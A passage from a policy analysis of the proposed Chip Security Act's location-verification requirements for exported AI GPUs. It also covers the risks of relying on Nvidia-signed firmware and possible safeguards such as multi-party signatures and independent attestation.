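The requirement would apply to exports (shipments out of the United States), re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another), and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within a foreign country). It would not cover servers that stay in the United States. Most of the world's AI computing power is there, so the Act would be a poor basis for general rules on how companies train AI models.

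The Act also leaves out ordinary CPUs and chips that mainly route network traffic. An NVL72's switch chips appear to be in the second group, so someone could export a spare switch tray without a location-verification mechanism. A complete rack would still be covered because it contains GPUs. The rack's mechanism could in principle run on its switch trays. However, a limit on the size of NVLink groups wouldn't count as one, because it doesn't show where the rack is.

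Three other limits are weaker than they first appear. The amendment says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require:

- a mechanism that may hinder a product's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which disables a chip outside an approved area)
- a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware
- a mechanism that meaningfully undermines the product's cybersecurity.

The amendment doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid one either. It also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law. If one of those powers allowed Commerce to make a kill switch a condition of an export license, the amendment wouldn't clearly prevent that. Companies that wanted firm protection from such a requirement would need the law to say that Commerce "may not" impose it. Nvidia could also add a kill switch voluntarily.

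Still, the wording would influence the first set of rules. Commerce would have trouble claiming that the Act called for a kill switch, and companies could cite the clause in court. The limit on physical changes also favors retrofits, because a location check would have to work on hardware that companies already make.

Commerce could waive the requirements altogether only if the mechanisms unduly burdened US competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and existing export powers were inadequate to address the volume of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

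### An HGX server in Malaysia that never moves

Under the June amendment, the Act wouldn't impose a general requirement to retrofit chips already in use. If a Malaysian cloud company bought a server with eight H100s in 2025 and has kept it in the same data center, no one would have to add a mechanism, because the export has already happened.

Commerce could still verify the ownership and location of a product that "has been exported", which seems to include past exports, and enter the result in its record. But its power to demand information from companies mainly refers to a product "being exported", so the server's original seller could argue that it didn't have to help.

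Many servers sold after the Act became law would probably also lack a mechanism. If the president signed it on December 31, 2026, Commerce's report would be due by late July 2027, its proposed rules by late September and the final rule by the end of December. A server exported in the summer of 2027 could therefore leave without a mechanism. If the market kept growing at its recent rate, chips sold during 2027 would provide about 60% of all the AI computing power in existence at the end of that year. Much of it would stay in the United States, but the exported part could still be large compared with everything sold abroad before.

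### The same server after a resale

If the Malaysian company sold the server to another company in Malaysia in 2028, after the final rule took effect, the sale would be an in-country transfer. The server would then need a mechanism, even though it had none when it left the factory. The same would be true if the buyer were in Thailand, because the sale would be a re-export.

Nvidia and the server maker take no part in this sale and may not know about it. The duty would most likely fall on the Malaysian seller, unless Commerce decided otherwise. The seller could pay for audits at the buyer's site. It could also install Nvidia's software, if by then Nvidia offered a location check that worked on Hopper GPUs and Commerce accepted it.

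This is the closest the Act would come to requiring a retrofit. Controls would spread gradually through the second-hand market as long as sellers followed the rules. A seller working with smugglers would have no more reason to install the software than before, although prosecutors could charge its absence as another violation.

Renting out the server might not count as a transfer, because the owner would keep the machine. Under the first part of the amendment, Commerce would study ways to detect illegal access as well as diversion, but the main requirement mentions only diversion. Other export rules would have to cover a Chinese company that rented the server remotely.

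### A new NVL72 rack from a server maker

In the third case, Dell ships a new NVL72 rack to a Malaysian cloud provider in 2028. The requirement would clearly apply, whether Dell exported the rack from a factory in Texas or re-exported it, subject to US law, from one in Taiwan.

Dell would probably have the duty if Commerce chose exporters, and Nvidia would if Commerce chose chip designers. The choice may make little practical difference for a location check, because Dell can't change the signed firmware on the GPUs and would need Nvidia's version of any check that ran there. Dell could comply with an audit requirement without Nvidia's help by sending someone to count the rack's 18 compute trays and read their serial numbers.

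Commerce would also have to decide whether the mechanism protects the rack as a whole or each GPU in it. If the rack counts as a single product, one location check might be enough, but the operator could then sell several compute trays while the rest of the rack continued to pass. The GPUs are covered products too, so Commerce could close this gap by requiring each of the 72 to pass its own location check. That would favor putting the check in the GPU rather than in a controller that manages the tray or rack.

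### Whether companies could comply

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, however, discussed the technical details with Nvidia representatives and recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review.

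Foster's account is open to doubt because he cosponsors the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation. But Nvidia's November announcement about foreign neoclouds supports his account, because it would be odd for the company to require them to verify the location of their GPUs if it thought location checks were infeasible.

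The two statements can both be true. Nvidia might be able to estimate which country a Blackwell GPU is in while a smaller chip company has no comparable software. A rough estimate may also fall short of the "reliable verification" that the Act calls for, especially if the operator is trying to deceive the checker. The SIA's objection is strongest against a rule requiring every chip, old or new, to pass a tamper-resistant location check within a year.

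The June amendment asks Commerce to recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective, and it accepts audits and company statements, which need no new technology. The committee's March version already allowed audits. Companies could still object to the cost or the paperwork, but inspecting a data center seems clearly feasible.

### Whether the rules would catch smugglers

These concessions have left the Act open to the opposite criticism. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, points out that "periodic" audits don't have to be random or at short notice. Nuclear inspectors use surprise visits because a site that is warned can hide what it is doing. An operator that had sold its servers would instead need to show machines it no longer had, and with enough warning it might borrow some. An auditor could catch this by comparing the GPUs' identity numbers with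 sales records, but not by counting the servers.

Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The first assessment of stronger mechanisms would be due two years after the Act became law, and Commerce could take another two years to require them, so a law signed in December 2026 might not produce stronger mechanisms until the end of 2030. Both periods are maximums, so Rehman wants Americans to press Commerce to move faster. Nvidia has released new GPU generations much more often than every four years, so even a rule issued promptly would need repeated updates.

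Keeping a record of exported products would also be optional for Commerce, which Rehman considers a mistake. The record may matter more than the choice of mechanism, because investigators would need it to trace a missing server. Under the June amendment, Commerce could also leave out the duty to report failed checks. An exporter that discovered a problem might then not have to tell anyone unless another rule required it.

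Foster doesn't think the Act is enough either. According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. Such a law would need the kind of restriction that the Chip Security Act avoids, and audits couldn't provide that restriction. For Nvidia's GPUs, the license check would almost certainly have to be in firmware that Nvidia signs.

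## What it means for one company to hold this control

Under a law like the one Foster is planning, Nvidia would write and sign the code that controls whether most of the world's AI computing power can run. Even under the milder Chip Security Act, many exporters would depend on Nvidia for location checks. Relying on one company would make either law easier to carry out, but a mistake or an abuse of power there would do more damage.

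### Why a regulator might prefer one company

A regulator that wanted a control in the GPUs' firmware would need an agreement only with Nvidia, and the same code would run in every brand of server. If the control were in the host BMC instead, the regulator would have to negotiate with Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and every other server maker, and test each one's firmware.

That agreement would cover nearly all the GPUs a smuggler might want. SOMO, a Dutch organization that investigates multinational companies, cites estimates that Nvidia still has more than 90% of the market for data center GPUs in 2026. Nvidia's share of all AI computing power is about 63%, because that total includes chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. Smugglers would have trouble buying those chips, so the 90% figure is more relevant to export enforcement.

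Security fixes would pass through fewer companies. When AMI fixes a flaw in its host BMC firmware, each server maker still has to build the fix into its own version, which can take months. Nvidia can write and sign a fix for its controllers itself, though some customers still get it through a server maker.

A weak or dishonest server maker could also do less harm. An insider working with smugglers, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, could ship host BMC firmware with the control removed, but couldn't change the GPU firmware without Nvidia's signing key. Still, the firmware wouldn't stop the insider from selling the servers to a sham company.

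### Stolen keys and faulty updates

Suppose ten server makers each controlled a tenth of the world's AI servers, and each had a 1% chance per year of having its signing key stolen. There would be about one theft every ten years, exposing 10% of the servers. If Nvidia held a single key with the same 1% risk, there would be about one theft every 100 years, exposing all of the servers. The average exposure is 1% of the servers per year in both cases, and Nvidia may well protect its key better than a small server maker would. The objection to a single key is therefore that its worst case is larger. A country could cope with losing a tenth of its AI computing power for a week much more easily than losing most of it.

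Nvidia is better placed than the server makers to run a control against smuggling. A smuggler can choose which brand to buy, so if each server maker ran its own control, the whole system would be only as effective as the weakest one.

The damage an attacker could do also depends on the type of control. A thief with the key to a GPU's firmware could remove a location check from machines they could access, but would have to trick other operators into installing harmful firmware. Expiring licenses would be more dangerous because an attacker who shut down the service that issued them could stop GPUs around the world without installing any firmware.

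Faulty updates are a more ordinary risk. Large operators can protect themselves by trying new firmware on a few trays before installing it everywhere. They can do this because Nvidia can't force them to update, which weakens enforcement but also limits the damage from Nvidia's mistakes. Testing would still miss some faults. A license check that mishandled a certain date, for example, could pass every trial and then stop all the GPUs on that date.

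### A seller that polices its own customers

Nvidia has already investigated customers, and Megaspeed is the best-known case. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. According to Mollman, Huang told the Senate hearing on December 3 that this was because Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia inspect some of the equipment in its data centers. So a seller's inspections can reveal warning signs and lead to action. But Nvidia had certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, so it had an earlier decision to defend, which an outside inspector would not have had.

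Nvidia has little reason to ignore smuggling just to keep one customer. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports over about three years equal 4% of what Nvidia now earns in a quarter, and a scandal could cost much more. Nvidia has a stronger incentive to overlook smuggling across a whole region, where strict checks might slow many sales at once. Nvidia also helps neoclouds finance their purchases of its chips, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026). Reporting one of those companies might damage a business that owed Nvidia money.

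Nvidia also tries to influence the rules it would enforce. Its industry association opposed the Chip Security Act, and in its export license applications, Nvidia has argued that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. Senator Warren asked whether that described the risk accurately, and Huang defended the argument.

Officials may also find it hard to stand up to such an important company. Stanciuc (2026) relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in. This doesn't prove that the lawyer caused the halt. But the same department would write the rules under the Chip Security Act, and if it relied on Nvidia to run its controls, it would have one more reason to avoid a conflict with the company.

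### Nvidia's new compliance roles and the dispute over its chief executive

In his written statement to the Senate, Huang described several changes inside Nvidia. The company has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence to help lead its export control team. Its board has a new National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. Huang, the chief executive, is also having the chief security officer report directly to him.

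The board committee is the most promising of these, because a board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive. Direct access to Huang gives the security officer more influence but no independence from him. It is unclear from the statement whether the compliance officer can block a sale, or whether anyone outside Nvidia will see the committee's findings. If no one outside does, buyers and governments would have to take Nvidia's word that it used its controls properly.

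Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later, and President Trump claimed credit. The board cited input from the US government and said Huang's return posed no national security risk, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*. Huang denies sharing sensitive information with the executive or believing the executive was a Chinese agent, and Beijing also denies the allegation.

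The Justice Department had not opened a formal investigation of Huang before Trump intervened, according to BFM Bourse's *Nvidia : Aucune enquête formelle du ministère américain sur Jensen Huang*. Senior Democrats in both houses of Congress are now investigating the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

The dispute matters for hardware controls mainly because of the government's role in it. If officials are supposed to stop Nvidia from misusing a control, and Nvidia is supposed to refuse improper orders from officials, each must be able to oppose the other.

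### How a security rule could shut out competitors

A rule could favor Nvidia even if nobody intended it to. If the Commerce Department based its standard for location checks on what Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service can do, Nvidia could comply immediately. A smaller chip company would first have to develop a similar service and run servers around the world. Until it did, its customers might have trouble exporting its chips.

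Nvidia could also use a rule against companies that make parts for its systems. It could argue that a rack is secure only if every component can attest its firmware to Nvidia's service. A Broadcom switch or a cloud company's own network card would then fail the check, and the operator would have to buy Nvidia's version. Some of these requirements might improve security. To tell which, a regulator would need engineers who could judge whether a control had to involve the network card.

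### Competition inquiries in the United States, Europe and China

Competition authorities were investigating how Nvidia combines its products well before anyone proposed using those products to enforce export rules:

| Authority | Latest known stage | Bundled hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Still investigating in autumn 2026 | Accusations that buyers of GPUs had to take network equipment too | Concerns about Run:ai, which manages AI workloads |
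| European Commission | Still questioning companies in early 2026 | Questions about GPUs sold with network equipment | Questions about discounts on GPU software, then approval of the Run:ai purchase |
| French competition authority | Close to finishing in July 2026 | No specific complaint made public | Concern about dependence on CUDA |
| China's market regulator | Preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025 | Conditions on bundling from 2020 | Conditions on interoperability and open-source software |

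The US antitrust investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden. It covers the company's deals, stakes in other companies and sales practices, including whether it pressured buyers, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Officials are also asking whether buying Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI. Seyfferth (2026), in *Semafor: US-Justiz ermittelt auch kartellrechtlich gegen Nvidia*, counted the antitrust inquiry in November among three Justice Department proceedings that could affect the company. The department has also subpoenaed Nvidia in a separate investigation of alleged chip smuggling, according to sources quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026).

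The accusations about bundling became public in 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ*, officials examined whether Nvidia forced cloud providers to buy its network equipment along with its GPUs and delayed orders from customers who also used rival chips. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft worried Nvidia would deliver more slowly if Microsoft didn't buy Nvidia's network cables. These are claims by competitors and customers. Nvidia denied them, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024) that it "wins on merit" and obeys all laws.

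Scott Bickley, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Fortune (2024) a month later that he thought the department would struggle to prove its case. He said Nvidia strongly encouraged customers to use its racks but let the biggest ones use their own equipment, and that officials would probably need to find the requirement in contracts. He spoke before Vera Rubin, whose Nvidia-designed layout limits what cloud companies can change. A customer might now accept a bundle because the tray leaves little room for anything else, even if no contract requires it.

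Of these inquiries, the one into Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai has come closest to examining management software. Run:ai made software that distributes AI jobs among GPUs, and Nvidia bought the company for $700 million in December 2024. Before the purchase, the European Commission asked customers whether Nvidia had offered them discounts for buying GPU software and hardware together, according to Reuters' *EU watchdog probes potential Nvidia hardware bundling as it scrutinises Run:ai deal* (2024). The Commission approved the deal, and Nvidia has since challenged the Commission's power to review small mergers, Verdict reports. Like other schedulers, Run:ai's software records which customer submitted each job, so an operator that uses it keeps that information in Nvidia's software too.

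The Commission has also looked at network equipment. Digital Watch's *EU probes Nvidia’s sales practices amid antitrust concerns* describes preliminary questionnaires about whether Nvidia ties this equipment to GPUs. More recently, the Commission asked companies how they define data center components and whether similar products outside data centers are equivalent, according to The Capitol Forum's *EU Nvidia Scrutiny Intensifies with New Questions on Data Center Components* (2026). The answers could help the Commission decide whether GPUs and network cards are separate products, which it would need to establish before accusing Nvidia of tying them.

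Investigators raided Nvidia's offices in France in September 2023. In July 2026, the antitrust regulator's chief investigator said the investigation was nearly finished but gave no date for a decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). On December 4, France hosted a meeting of G7 competition authorities about the key inputs for AI (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7*).

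China's case against Nvidia concerns the company's $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of network equipment, in 2020. The Chinese regulator approved the deal with seven conditions. Five are public and cover bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and the protection of information, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal*. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law in connection with the deal, and said it would investigate further.

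The two secret conditions became a US political issue in December 2026. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, said that Nvidia, in return for China's approval, had promised not to move critical technology to the United States. Reuters couldn't establish whether that promise was one of the two conditions, and Nvidia declined to comment, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026). If Moolenaar is right, a foreign government has obtained a private commitment from Nvidia about its technology. Buyers would want to know about any similar commitment concerning firmware.

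Nothing made public in these inquiries concerns the HMC, the attestation service or the keys for GPU firmware. A finding against bundling could limit Nvidia's control, for example by requiring it to support other companies' network cards, but the GPUs would still need firmware signed by Nvidia.

### How China and other foreign buyers have reacted

China's cybersecurity agency asked Nvidia whether its products contained back doors that could give the United States access. Nvidia strongly denied that they did, The Decoder reports, and software experts told Reuters that a chip's location can be checked without weakening its security. But a Chinese operator may worry more about what a later update could contain, and could reasonably refuse updates for that reason.

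Suspicion of hidden controls hasn't stopped Chinese organizations from wanting Nvidia's hardware. Universities were still buying restricted Nvidia chips in January 2026, and the US government expected enough demand that it banned Chinese companies from renting them abroad. For many buyers, the chips' performance seems to outweigh the risk. A publicly announced shutdown function would give them a much stronger reason not to buy.

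Buyers in friendly countries have a recent example of an American company cutting off access to AI. In June 2026, the US government barred all non-Americans from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced AI models. Anthropic took the models down for everyone (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the episode showed that Europe and Canada could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took it as a reason to "build out and diversify".

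Anthropic can stop serving its models at any time because it runs them in data centers that it controls or rents, but a GPU in Montreal keeps working even if the United States blocks further sales to Canada. Owning GPUs therefore gives some protection against being cut off, which an operating license would remove. The June order also had wider effects than its wording required, because blocking only foreigners proved impractical. A license system for GPUs might avoid this by using each chip's identity number, but only if the sales records were accurate.

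Huang told senators that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first. A foreign buyer could accept the first and still see the second as a reason to look for another supplier. Nvidia's November requirement gives foreign neoclouds a more practical reason, because they have to use Fleet Intelligence and American neoclouds don't.

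Some large customers are already moving to other chips, but hardly any of that movement is clearly a reaction to Nvidia's control. The shift is largest at Google and Amazon, which design their own chips. TrendForce relays a view that standardized trays could push more cloud companies in this direction, though ordinary enterprises would probably stay with standard servers. A European company that switched to AMD's or Google's chips would still depend on an American supplier. Huawei is the main alternative outside the United States, but it had only about 4% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and choosing it would mean depending on a Chinese company instead.

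### Signatures from several parties

One way to divide Nvidia's power is to require more than one party to approve a restriction, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues recommend for enforcement actions. The parties could be Nvidia, a regulator and an independent laboratory.

The choice of rule matters a lot. Suppose each party has a 1% chance per year of losing its key to thieves, and a 1% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign when Nvidia needs to release an urgent fix. If these events are independent, the results are:

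| Who has to sign | Chance per year that thieves could sign | Chance of blocking an urgent fix |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia alone | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two parties | 0.01% | 2% |
| Any two of three parties | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three parties | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring keys from any two of three parties improves both numbers. The real gain would be smaller, because the parties might store their keys with the same software, and one flaw could then expose every key.

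The hardware on existing boards presumably checks for one signature from Nvidia. Cryptographers can split a key into shares, so that several parties have to cooperate to produce one ordinary signature. That signature would pass the same check, so this method could be retrofitted to existing boards. However, Nvidia has held the whole key since it made the boards, so everyone else would have to trust that it had kept no copy.

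Requiring more signatures on firmware would take more time, and the other signers would need enough expertise to understand what they approved. Choosing the signers is also a political problem. If all the signers were American, a buyer in France would gain protection from Nvidia's mistakes but not from the US government. If the French government could block a restriction, the United States couldn't count on using one against a French company.

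### Independent attestation services

Nvidia publishes the code of its Fleet Intelligence agent, but it uses its own servers to determine whether a GPU passes the integrity check. Another organization could run this check instead. Intel's service can already do so using Nvidia's reference values.

A verification service run independently of Nvidia would make it harder for Nvidia to pass a favored customer's machines or fail a competitor's. It would also keep checks running during an outage at Nvidia, if it had recent copies of the reference values and the list of revoked certificates. If Nvidia had to publish every change to that list in a permanent public record, an operator could prove that Nvidia had revoked the certificates for the operator's GPUs.

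Someone would have to pay for an independent checking service, and operators would have to trust another organization with data about their machines. Nvidia would still issue the certificates and decide which firmware was genuine. The checker could confirm that a GPU was running Nvidia's official firmware, but not that the firmware was harmless.

### Open and inspectable firmware

Publishing the firmware's source code would help with that problem. An outside expert could read the code, compile it and compute the fingerprint of the result. If the fingerprint matched the one a GPU reported during attestation, the GPU would be running the code the expert had read. For this to work, Nvidia would have to make its build process repeatable, so that the same source code always produced an identical file.

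Publishing Nvidia's code would be the best answer to the suspicion of back doors, because a government wouldn't have to rely on the company's denials. Operators could also see whether an update contained a restriction before installing it. But publication might reveal trade secrets to competitors, and attackers could search the code for flaws. A less risky compromise is to let a few government laboratories inspect the code in private, though buyers elsewhere would have to trust those laboratories.

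Even if Nvidia published the firmware's source code, nobody else could install a corrected version, because Nvidia would still hold the signing key. Experts also couldn't rule out a hidden function in the chip's circuits, which the source code doesn't describe.

### Controls held by server makers and operators

The host BMC could independently check what the GPUs report. If eight GPUs reported 65 watts each while the server's power supplies delivered 10 kilowatts, at least one of the readings would be wrong. Falsifying both would require changing firmware from two companies. A cloud company that writes its own host BMC firmware could use the same comparison to check whether Nvidia's firmware was working as promised.

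Operators could also veto updates through Device Ownership Transfer, which Nvidia's switch trays may already support. This would protect foreign buyers from updates they hadn't agreed to.

Dividing control would bring back the problems that relying on one company avoids. A regulator would have to deal with dozens of server makers, and anyone trying to evade the rules could bribe or deceive the weakest one. Giving operators a veto would also protect smugglers as well as it protects legitimate users such as hospitals.

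The safeguards needed depend on what the control does. For location checks, open agent code and an independent attestation service might be enough, since a wrong answer leads only to an investigation. For a control that can stop GPUs, requiring several signatures would be worth the delay. The hardest choice is whether operators should be able to override it in an emergency. An override would let a dishonest operator keep its GPUs running, but an honest operator without one would depend on the signers to correct a mistake in time.
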